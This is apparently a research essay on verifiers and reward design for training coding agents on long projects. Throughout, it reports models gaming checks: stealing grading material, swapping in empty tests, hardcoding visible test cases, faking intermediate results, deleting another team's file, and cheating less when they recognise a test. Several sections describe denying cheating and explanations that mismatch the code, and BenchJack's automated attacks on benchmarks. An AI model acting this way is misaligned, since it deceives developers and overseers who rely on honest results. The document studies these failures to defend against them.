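Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software in the early version of MirrorCode. The current version uses a separate scoring machine and has held up against agents told to cheat.

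### Why instructions aren't enough

Telling the agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it, though it takes much less work than closing off the verifier. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested such instructions for the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking challenges. Without them, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Together, the prompts reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest one, and four cheated more in response to a prompt. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing machinery, which is probably worse for training.

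Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is no more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on security tasks, and most wouldn't admit it.

In projects with several agents, agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had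 seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

A designer who catches a cheat should delete it from anything other agents can read. Each rollout should also start on a fresh machine, without files or notes from earlier rollouts. Sharing notes between rollouts could save a lot of repeated work on a long project, but it would also pass on every cheat the agents had found.

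### 1,300 attempts at SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of a closed-off verifier on long projects. The researchers estimate that each of its 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, so the longest would take about ten weeks of full-time work. Eight tasks are rewrites of existing software, such as a C compiler in Rust. Five are copies of products such as Slack and Excel, five involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. The agents had between two and ten hours for each task.

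Most tasks come with visible tests, but hidden checks determine the score. These fall into six families, and many tasks use more than one.

| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| Large test suites | About 3,600 tests for a Rust version of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers |
| Comparison with an existing program | About 900 C programs, compared with GCC |
| Speed limits, once the output is correct | A graphics-processor program that must finish within 10.4 milliseconds |
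| Replaying held-out inputs | 2,000 recorded requests to a web application |
| Integrity checks | Making sure that a decompressor doesn't call the standard one |
| An AI agent using the product | Signing up and posting a message in a chat application |

Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues confirmed that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed 12 exploits the agents found.

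They then ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task. Each combination succeeded in less than 30% of its attempts. An AI judge checked the record of every attempt, the submitted files and the verifier's output for signs of cheating. It found that 13.8% of the attempts included some step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file or drafting a way around the tests. It also found that 132 attempts (10.2%) submitted a clear exploit, none of which earned a reward.

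| Model | Attempts | Took a step towards an exploit | Submitted an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
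| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ most for the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 took a step towards an exploit in nine attempts but submitted an exploit in only one of them, whereas GPT-5.5 took such a step in 57 attempts and submitted an exploit in 52. Probing the verifier is thus a poor predictor of what a model finally submits. A designer who punishes every suspicious command would mostly be punishing attempts that end in an exploit for GPT-5.5, but attempts that don't for Claude Opus 4.8.

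The attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. If the training system updates the model on whichever rollouts finish first, the early batches will contain too many exploits. A penalty for long attempts would also favor exploits.

Two cases show why a single defence wouldn't have been enough. In the Kubernetes task, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided after about 25 steps that the honest work was infeasible. It knew the verifier would restore the original tests, so it set up its build process to replace the restored tests with 3,005 empty ones, enough to meet the task's minimum of 3,000 passing tests. Checks on the tests and the build tools caught this.

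In the other, subtler case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had done a lot of honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in web browsers. One part of the interpreter was supposed to reject invalid programs, but the model made it recognise and reject only those in the visible test suite. The code looked like a real checker, so a scan for suspicious commands would have missed it. The cheat failed because the verifier rebuilt its tests from the specification when scoring, so the stored answers no longer matched.

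Cutting off the internet wouldn't have stopped either attempt. Desai and colleagues report that every exploit they identified worked entirely on the agent's own machine.

They warn that the rates are lower bounds, because the judge can only detect cheating that leaves a trace. For example, it would miss an agent that quietly fitted its code to the visible tests. This also weakens the claim that no exploit succeeded, since a successful exploit that left no trace would have been counted as an honest pass.

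Even taken at face value, zero in 1,300 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.23%. At that rate, about 90% of the rewards would be genuine for an agent that honestly solved 2% of its attempts, and about 68% for one that solved 0.5%. So a verifier with a perfect record over 1,300 attempts could still be too weak for the hardest tasks. Unlike an agent in training, these models also weren't learning from the verifier's scores.

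### Sending an attacker first

A designer can find many of these holes in advance by having an AI agent look for them. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to do this. It first maps how a benchmark computes its scores and where the tested agent's files or outputs enter that process. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, including answers shipped with the task, AI judges that follow instructions hidden in a submission, and scorers that run on the tested agent's machine. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring procedure. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a tested model, which keeps BenchJack from reporting flaws that no agent could exploit.

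BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task, including on FrontierSWE, which consists of very long software tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws caused nearly all the damage. The most common causes were letting the agent and the scorer share an environment and trusting output that the agent could change. A designer with limited time should fix those two problems before checking tasks one by one.

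Patching known exploits often left a benchmark open to new ones. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, after which the original exploits almost never worked. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. In the four that improved, the agent and the scorer had been well separated from the start. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and BenchJack found no exploits on two of them.

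This is a good argument for choosing the right architecture before writing any tests, but weaker evidence that the repaired benchmarks are safe. Wang and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for both the attacks and the repairs, so the two may have shared blind spots. It would be sensible to attack with several companies' models, and to repeat the attack when a stronger one comes out. For a training environment, the designer should also attack with the model about to be trained, since that model will be searching for holes during training.

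An exploit written by an attacker shows that cheating is possible, and the Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often models cheat unprompted. Thaman gave 13 models tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up code, that could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. The prompts didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Fixed rules then checked each model's commands and files for six kinds of exploit. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, disagreed with three of the flags, and found no missed exploits.

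Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model was tested on only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of a few percent. Simple hardening, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's machine, cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. It didn't reduce the number of tasks solved.

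That's a large effect for little work, and the unchanged success rate suggests the agents didn't need the shortcuts. The result may not carry over to projects where honest success is rare, because an agent that loses one shortcut there has more reason to look for another.

Thaman's tasks also show how to protect a project with many stages. In the chained tasks, each step uses the previous step's output, and the most common exploit was to invent an intermediate result to skip the demanding work needed to produce it. The grader recomputed each result and rejected the invented ones. An emulator project could do the same by checking the processor's recorded state before giving credit for the picture on the screen.

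### Planting shortcuts

AI judges miss some cheating and flag some honest work, and reading every attempt by hand is too slow. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids both problems by deliberately adding shortcuts to the tasks, each built so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. The benchmark also varies how much information about the shortcut the prompt includes, to test whether warning agents about known exploits also prevents exploits not covered by the warning.

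For example, a designer could leave a file of plausible but slightly wrong answers in an emulator project. An agent that reproduced those errors would almost certainly have used the file. Planted shortcuts can also test the other detectors. If agents used planted shortcuts 50 times and an AI judge caught 40 of them, the judge probably misses at least a fifth of real cheating. The true figure could be much higher, because a shortcut designed to be detectable is easier to spot than one an agent invents.

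The method's weakness is that models may recognise the trap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the model, in one line at the start of a task with a planted shortcut, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on a single task. But if they hold up, a low cheating rate on planted shortcuts will be less and less reliable as evidence of how a model treats a real flaw.

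### Do the newest models still cheat?

In the December 2026 TechRadar story *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA also reported rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

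The figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models are much lower than GPT-5.5's 26% on SWE-Marathon, but the two tests measure different things. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary or defeating the point of a task, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That is little evidence of whether the same model would rewrite a test suite after failing for ten hours. The ranking also compares companies' models at one time, so it can't establish how much cheating has fallen.

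The same models cheated more often on a benchmark of planted shortcuts that peralice was still developing. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, compared with 4.1% for each on Gray Swan's scenarios. In some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the numbers in the model's explanations differed from those in the code, though the explanations sounded honest enough that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged those runs by mistake. On an ordinary task with a real flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured.

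Some developers have probably made real progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is a small fraction of most competitors' on the same scenarios, and Claude models also had low rates on SWE-Marathon. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted an exploit in 0.5% of its SWE-Marathon attempts, while its predecessor tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at early MirrorCode. The change of model may explain part of that gap, but the environment probably explains a lot of it.

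A finished model's cheating rate is also the wrong one to use for training. Developers measure it after trying to train cheating out, whereas a model partway through reinforcement learning may be learning to cheat. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on example answers cheated in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained with reinforcement learning from the start cheated in 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

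Even a 0.8% cheating rate would be too high if the verifier rewarded every cheat, because with honest success at 2%, only 71% of the rewards would be genuine. The designer should therefore measure how often the model cheats on the actual training tasks before training starts, and keep measuring during training. The scorer should stay off the agent's machine even if the rate is low.

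## Paying for partial progress without rewarding the appearance of it

If a verifier rewards only finished projects and the agent almost never finishes one, training has almost nothing to reinforce, even if the verifier is impossible to cheat. The designer can reward partial progress instead, but then the agent may learn to produce whatever the verifier counts as progress and never finish.

### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

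Training usually compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same task. *SAPO* (2026) describes the usual method, GRPO, which gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. The other 85% of groups give no signal because every attempt fails. Groups of 64 raise the chance to 47% but require four times as many attempts.

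Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a rare success count for more. A lone success in a group of 16 scores 3.9, whereas each success scores 1 when half the group succeeds. This helps if the lone success is genuine, but it scores the same 3.9 if it was achieved by cheating.

Even a genuine success carries little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may need millions of tokens to produce one result. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the agent passes 1% of the time. That result also applies equally to every action in the rollout. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that a successful attempt can include useless exploration, and a failed one may have found the fault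 and repaired half of it.

*SAPO* proposes learning from one rollout at a time, which avoids having to run a group of them. But the model still learns almost nothing from a failure that was expected. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, propose ranking a group's attempts. This can separate attempts that all failed, but it still requires a way to judge which failed attempt was better.

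### Nineteen updates a year

The longest MirrorCode run took 19 days. If every update had to wait for fresh rollouts of that length, a developer could make only about 19 updates a year, however many machines it bought. In *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on bug fixes from one public dataset reached its best score after 340 updates, which would take almost 18 years at 19 days each.

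Developers avoid some of the waiting by training asynchronously, so that the model keeps generating rollouts while the trainer updates it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, reports that this reduced the average time per update from 97 minutes to 51.

The drawback is that a long rollout comes from an out-of-date model. Liu and colleagues discard a rollout once it is more than four updates behind the current model. At their pace of one update every 11.6 minutes, the first actions in a 19-day rollout would be about 2,400 updates old by the end. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tests rollouts up to 1,024 updates old. That would allow an update every 27 minutes during a 19-day rollout, but the experiments used programming-contest problems with short answers, so they are weak evidence about projects that last weeks.

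Discarding old rollouts also favours quick ones, which were more likely to be exploits on SWE-Marathon. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar bias at the start of training, when only the short rollouts have finished. The team generates several batches before the first update so that long rollouts have time to finish.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) saw a small model drift towards programs that ran in under a second, even though slower ones scored better. They argue that an action lasting $\Delta t$ appears in the training data in proportion to $1/\Delta t$, so they multiply its update by $\Delta t$. With this correction, the model found slower programs that scored better, and its best solutions improved by 3.85% on average.

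Multiplying by duration could overcorrect, though. If each machine finishes its current program before drawing another, it completes slow and fast programs in the proportions the model chose. The bias then comes mostly from timeouts, discarded rollouts and the start of training. In that case, the correction would reinforce a correct solution more strongly if it wasted an hour. *Frontis-MA1* found that its asynchronous runs used fast and slow tasks about equally often.

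### How a fraction-of-tests reward can favour the wrong plan

The simplest way to reward partial progress is to score the final program by the fraction of tests it passes. This distinguishes between failed attempts without changing the verifier, but it can change which plan earns the most reward.

Suppose an emulator project has 100 tests, and the agent can choose between two designs. The simple design always passes 90 tests but can never pass the other 10 because its timing is wrong. The accurate design passes all 100 tests a fifth of the time, and otherwise the agent runs out of time with 40 passing.

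| Reward | Simple design | Accurate design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test | 0 | **0.20** |
| The same, plus the fraction of tests passed at the end | **0.90** | 0.72 |
| The same, plus potential-based shaping | 0 | **0.20** |

With the fraction added, the agent does better by choosing a design that can never work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without causing this. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which here could be the fraction of tests the program currently passes. When action $a$ moves the project from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra

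$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Ng and colleagues proved that any plan that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. They also proved that extra rewards of any other form can make a worse plan optimal in some tasks.

The agent has to lose reward when it undoes progress. In his slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A coding agent that earned reward for each repaired test and lost nothing for breaking one could keep earning reward by breaking and repairing the same test.

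The potential must also be zero wherever a rollout ends, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Over a rollout of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every plan, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on what the agent did, so it can change which plan is best. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this, because it deducts at the end what the agent gained along the way. In the example, the simple design gains 0.90 as its tests start to pass and loses 0.90 at the end. Adding the fraction of tests to the final reward has the same effect as omitting that deduction. The final potential should also be zero when the agent runs out of time, which is how most long rollouts will end.

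The deduction also removes the benefit of shaping for training algorithms that compare whole rollouts. With $\gamma = 1$, every rollout's total is its original reward minus the same constant, so the failed rollouts in a group still have equal totals. Shaping can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

A designer who scores whole rollouts could instead give the fraction of tests passed a small weight. In the example, at full weight, the accurate design is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 31% of the time. At a weight of 0.2, the threshold falls to 9%. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, the weight has to be about 0.02 or less. But when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO removes the effect of the small weight because it divides by the standard deviation, which scales small differences back up. The designer would have to leave out that division.

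### Paying for individual steps

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, show how badly step rewards can go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in at most 15 turns, each made up of one action and the reply to it. A working fix earned 10 points, a wrong one 0, an empty one −1 and no submission −2. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 points for correct formatting, a command that ran and a suitable tool choice.

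At those rates, an agent that spends all 15 turns on tidy searches and never submits earns 4 points, while one that submits a wrong fix after five turns earns 2. The model learned to search until its turns ran out. Its total reward kept rising while the share of tasks on which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

Sun and colleagues then added a gate, so that the step rewards counted only if the agent had submitted a non-empty change. Submissions rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, but the model solved 0.2% of tasks, or one in 500, both before and after training. The gate stopped the collapse, and the model learned to submit changes but not to fix bugs. Submissions rose more slowly under a stricter gate that required a working fix, and such a gate would give no step rewards to an agent that never succeeds. When Cui and colleagues retested the method with a much more capable model, it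 scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for ordinary GRPO.

Liu and colleagues use a gate to withhold reward from rollouts that pass the tests but break the rules, for instance by calling tools in the wrong format. Training still collapsed at first, because the software that read the model's commands silently repaired some malformed ones, which then still earned reward. Checking the model's raw output prevented the collapse.

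Yang, He-Yueya and Liang designed their partial credit more carefully. A separate, frozen copy of the model adds print statements to the agent's program, such as one reporting that the data has loaded. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each of seven expected messages it prints adds 0.1. A valid submission gets its real score instead, usually between −1 and 1. With this partial credit, the best solutions were 22% better.

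An agent could print the messages itself, but it would gain at most 0.7 and still score far below any working program. Partial credit like this can rank failures without letting any of them outscore a success. However, the large penalty makes the agent cautious. A method that scores 0.9 but crashes 5% of the time averages about 0.4, so the agent would choose a safe method that scores 0.6.

*SWE-MILE* comes closest to potential-based shaping. After each action that changes the code, the training system repeats the change in a separate copy of the project and runs the verifier's tests there while the agent carries on. The agent gets credit for the change in potential. For bug fixes, the main part of the potential is

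$$\Phi = p - 0.1\,[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of the target tests now fixed, $b$ is the share of previously passing tests now broken, and the bracket is 1 if anything is broken. Fixing half the target tests while breaking 1% of the others gives 0.395. The agent also gets a little credit for opening the files that the real fix changed.

Adding these credits raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.4% to 63.8%. On NL2Repo-Bench, where agents write whole repositories, the model scored 33.1, compared with 28.0 for GRPO. These results are among the best for step rewards on software. The test runs added only about two seconds to each rollout.

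Cui and colleagues don't take the credit back at the end, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. Their version for whole repositories also has a loophole. It adds 0.1 to the reward for each test gained, up to three tests per action, and subtracts 0.1 for each test lost, up to six. An agent could break 99 tests in one action for a penalty of 0.6, then gain 9.9 by repairing them three at a time. Their model probably didn't learn this, since it took fewer turns than the one trained with GRPO, but a longer project would give an agent more opportunity to do it. Carrying the rest of the penalty over to later actions would close the loophole.

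Another option is to predict the final reward before the rollout ends. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) does this with an AI judge, and its model scored 1.9 points higher than one trained on full rollouts while using about half the tokens. Saving half of a 19-day rollout would be very attractive. But a predicted reward rewards the agent for looking as though it will succeed, so the designer should keep running some rollouts to the end to check the predictions.

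For an emulator, milestones with their own hidden tests seem safer to reward than tidy commands or predictions. The agent could earn credit when its emulated processor matches recordings from the console, and again when its video chip draws the right picture. Credit for each milestone should depend on the earlier tests still passing, and finishing should be worth much more than all the milestones together. The designer also has to avoid milestones that force one internal design on the agent.

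### Shortening the road

The designer can also shorten the task without changing the reward. If each rollout starts from a saved project with four days of work left, training can fit about 91 updates into a year instead of 19, and the agent should succeed more often. It still has to pass the final tests, so the change adds no incentive to stop early.

But what the agent learns depends on where the saved project comes from. If it comes from an earlier rollout, it may contain hidden faults or stored answers, and the agent would then earn reward for building on them. If the designer makes it by deleting parts of a finished program, the agent practises on cleaner code than it would write itself. Either way, the agent doesn't learn how to begin a project unless the starting points gradually move back to an empty folder. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang tested a small version of starting from saved work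 by asking the model to improve an earlier solution in half of its attempts. The model did better on 10 of 12 tasks, and by 8% on average across all 12.

Training on shorter tasks gives many more updates, but it helps only if the skills carry over to longer tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained a model to imitate recorded examples, first on all the short ones and then on a selected half of the long ones. The model became more reliable than one trained on all the long examples. The longest cutoff was only 16,000 tokens, so this is weak evidence about whether training on bug fixes prepares a model to build an emulator.

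A model may also forget short tasks once it stops training on them. When Liu and colleagues stopped training their 4-billion-parameter model on tasks it had mastered, its average score on a sample of them fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 over the next 150 updates, while a 9-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. A designer who moves from short tasks to long ones should keep some short ones in training.

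### The longest rollouts in training

Published training runs use rollouts far shorter than 19 days. *T1* (2026) trains a model on command-line tasks, some of which take more than 300 turns, the most of any run in the table.

| Training run | Tasks | Length of a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Bug fixes | At most 15 turns |
| Cui and colleagues | Bug fixes | About 47 turns and 6 minutes on average |
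| Liu and colleagues | Bug fixes | At most 100 turns |
| *T1* | Command-line tasks | Up to 300 turns or more |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Machine-learning engineering | Within an average update time of 97 minutes |

The 97 minutes include waiting for the slowest program in the batch, so even these rollouts probably lasted no more than an hour or two. *Marathoner* (2026) mentions models that worked on a problem for 20 or 35 hours, but those models had already been trained. Leading companies may train on much longer rollouts without publishing the details, but nobody has publicly shown that any of these remedies works on rollouts that last days.

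### Few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should buy fewer and better tasks. They assume that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at \$15 per million and that a group has 64 attempts, so the compute for a task costs \$480 each time a developer trains on it, or \$2,400 over five uses. Spending only \$100 to make the task would then be a mistake, because a bad task wastes the full \$2,400 of compute.

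They run Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and they end the essay by recruiting engineers to build them. Their figure is probably too high, because a developer pays less for its own computing than it charges customers. If it charges customers three times what it pays, the five uses cost it \$800. The argument also shows only that quality is worth paying for, not that developers should spend as much on tasks as on computing.

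Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that quality matters. They found that a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward on nearly a third of 17,861 public tasks. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained two copies of a model, one with the old tests and one with the new. The copy trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other reached at most 55.5% in 350 updates. Improving quality doesn't require expensive handmade tasks. In a related experiment, an AI agent selected 7,500 tasks and rewrote some of the descriptions, and training on them worked better than training on 7,500 it had rejected.

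Expensive tasks are much easier to justify when a project takes months. At the price of the 19-day MirrorCode run, one group of 64 attempts costs about \$166,000, so it would be easy to defend spending a tenth of that on the verifier. A handful of such projects would still give a model few successes to learn from and little variety, so the designer would also need many cheaper, shorter tasks.

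## Grading the design and code quality that tests miss

Software that takes months to build usually stays in use for years, so its owners need more from it than correct outputs. Other developers have to be able to understand and extend it. It also has to be secure and easy to use, and its author has to make sensible choices about anything the specification leaves out. Tests can miss failures in these areas. For example, a chat server can pass every login test even if it stores passwords in plain text.

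Maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for that approval rate, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can.

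Newer models still lose a lot of credit when code quality is also graded. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 passes the correctness checks on 61.8% of them, but only 39.3% when its code must also pass checks for unnecessary code, local conventions and overall quality. Developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a framework for building websites, tested whether models use the framework's own functions unprompted. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 41% of runs, the best result so far. A model that writes its own replacement may pass the tests but leaves the maintainers with more code to look after.

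Good design seems achievable for current models. The task in Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) is to rewrite an unreliable collaborative document editor. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and human senior engineers scored 89 and 96. However, the benchmark covers only one project, and the next best model scored 63.

### Making agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to agents' code when they have to keep adding to it. Each of its 36 problems has between three and eight stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. It then has to extend the tool to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, make automatic corrections, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

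The agent sees one specification at a time and starts each checkpoint with only the code it has already written. The specifications describe what the program should do but not how to organise it, and all the tests are hidden.

To measure structural decay, Orlanski and colleagues give each function $f$ a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Here $SLOC$ is the number of lines of code, and $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one more than the number of points where the code can branch. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with $CC$ above 10. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

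Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines, partly because the model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. Across all the agents' code, average erosion was 0.68 and verbosity 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-run Python projects. The agents' code also got worse several times faster per step than the human projects, but this comparison is less fair because a checkpoint adds a major feature, while a human commit may change very little.

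No agent solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include the ones from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the earlier tests, its score was 28.1%. On Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra reaches 16.3%, only three more checkpoints out of 196. Its code is about half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded.

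It's less clear that erosion caused the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Perhaps eight checkpoints are too few for good structure to help, or the measure doesn't capture what makes code easy to extend.

Erosion would also be a poor reward because it's easy to manipulate. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and two of 25 lines with a complexity of 5. Their masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 80%. If the agent splits the large function into four equal pieces, each with a complexity of about 6, erosion falls to zero, even if the cuts are arbitrary and the code is harder to read.

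### Using later requests to test earlier design

A designer can reward good structure more directly by scoring how well the agent can change the program later. The agent builds the first version, then receives requests it couldn't have predicted, and part of its reward depends on meeting them without breaking anything. If there's a reference program, the designer can leave some of its features out of the first specification and ask for them later. The reference program then also supplies the right answers for the new tests.

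However, a strong agent may succeed despite a bad design by rewriting it. To measure the design itself, the designer could give every finished program to the same separate model, kept fixed during training, and record how often it succeeds and how much code it has to change. *LibraryDesignBench*, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, similarly has one agent write a library, then grades the library by the correctness and simplicity of the programs other agents write with it.

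Measuring design this way takes many requests, because success on each one is partly luck. Suppose the separate model completes 60% of requests on a well-designed program and 40% on a badly designed one. With ten independent requests for each, the worse design still scores higher about one time in eight. The extra attempts should add relatively little compute when the original project took an agent days. The designer should also include some projects with no later requests and penalise unnecessary code, or the agent may learn to prepare every program for changes that nobody requests.

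### AI judges that read, operate and inspect

Later requests won't reveal whether a page looks good or an error message is helpful. An AI judge can assess these qualities, and *The Verification Horizon* describes three kinds of judge.

The simplest judge reads a web page's source code, looks at screenshots, and scores the page against a rubric of about 26 criteria on average, covering function, content, appearance and ease of use. The Qwen Team compared its verdicts with human ones on 671 tasks and eight models. The rank correlations imply that it put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. But on single comparisons between two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would do about as well if people could also call a tie. Agreement on single comparisons matters more for training, because reinforcement learning compares a few attempts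 at one task, whereas ranking models averages out thousands of errors.

A screenshot also can't show whether a form works, so the team's browser judge operates the page. A model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and key presses, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. When the team trained a model with rewards from judges that scored only code or screenshots, it learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. With the browser judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

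In a separate experiment, the team had a model make four attempts at each task and trained it on the ones the browser judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its score on an automated benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545, but that benchmark appears to use the same kind of judge, so the human result is better evidence. The team didn't report a comparison with training on randomly chosen attempts, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself rather than the judge's choices.

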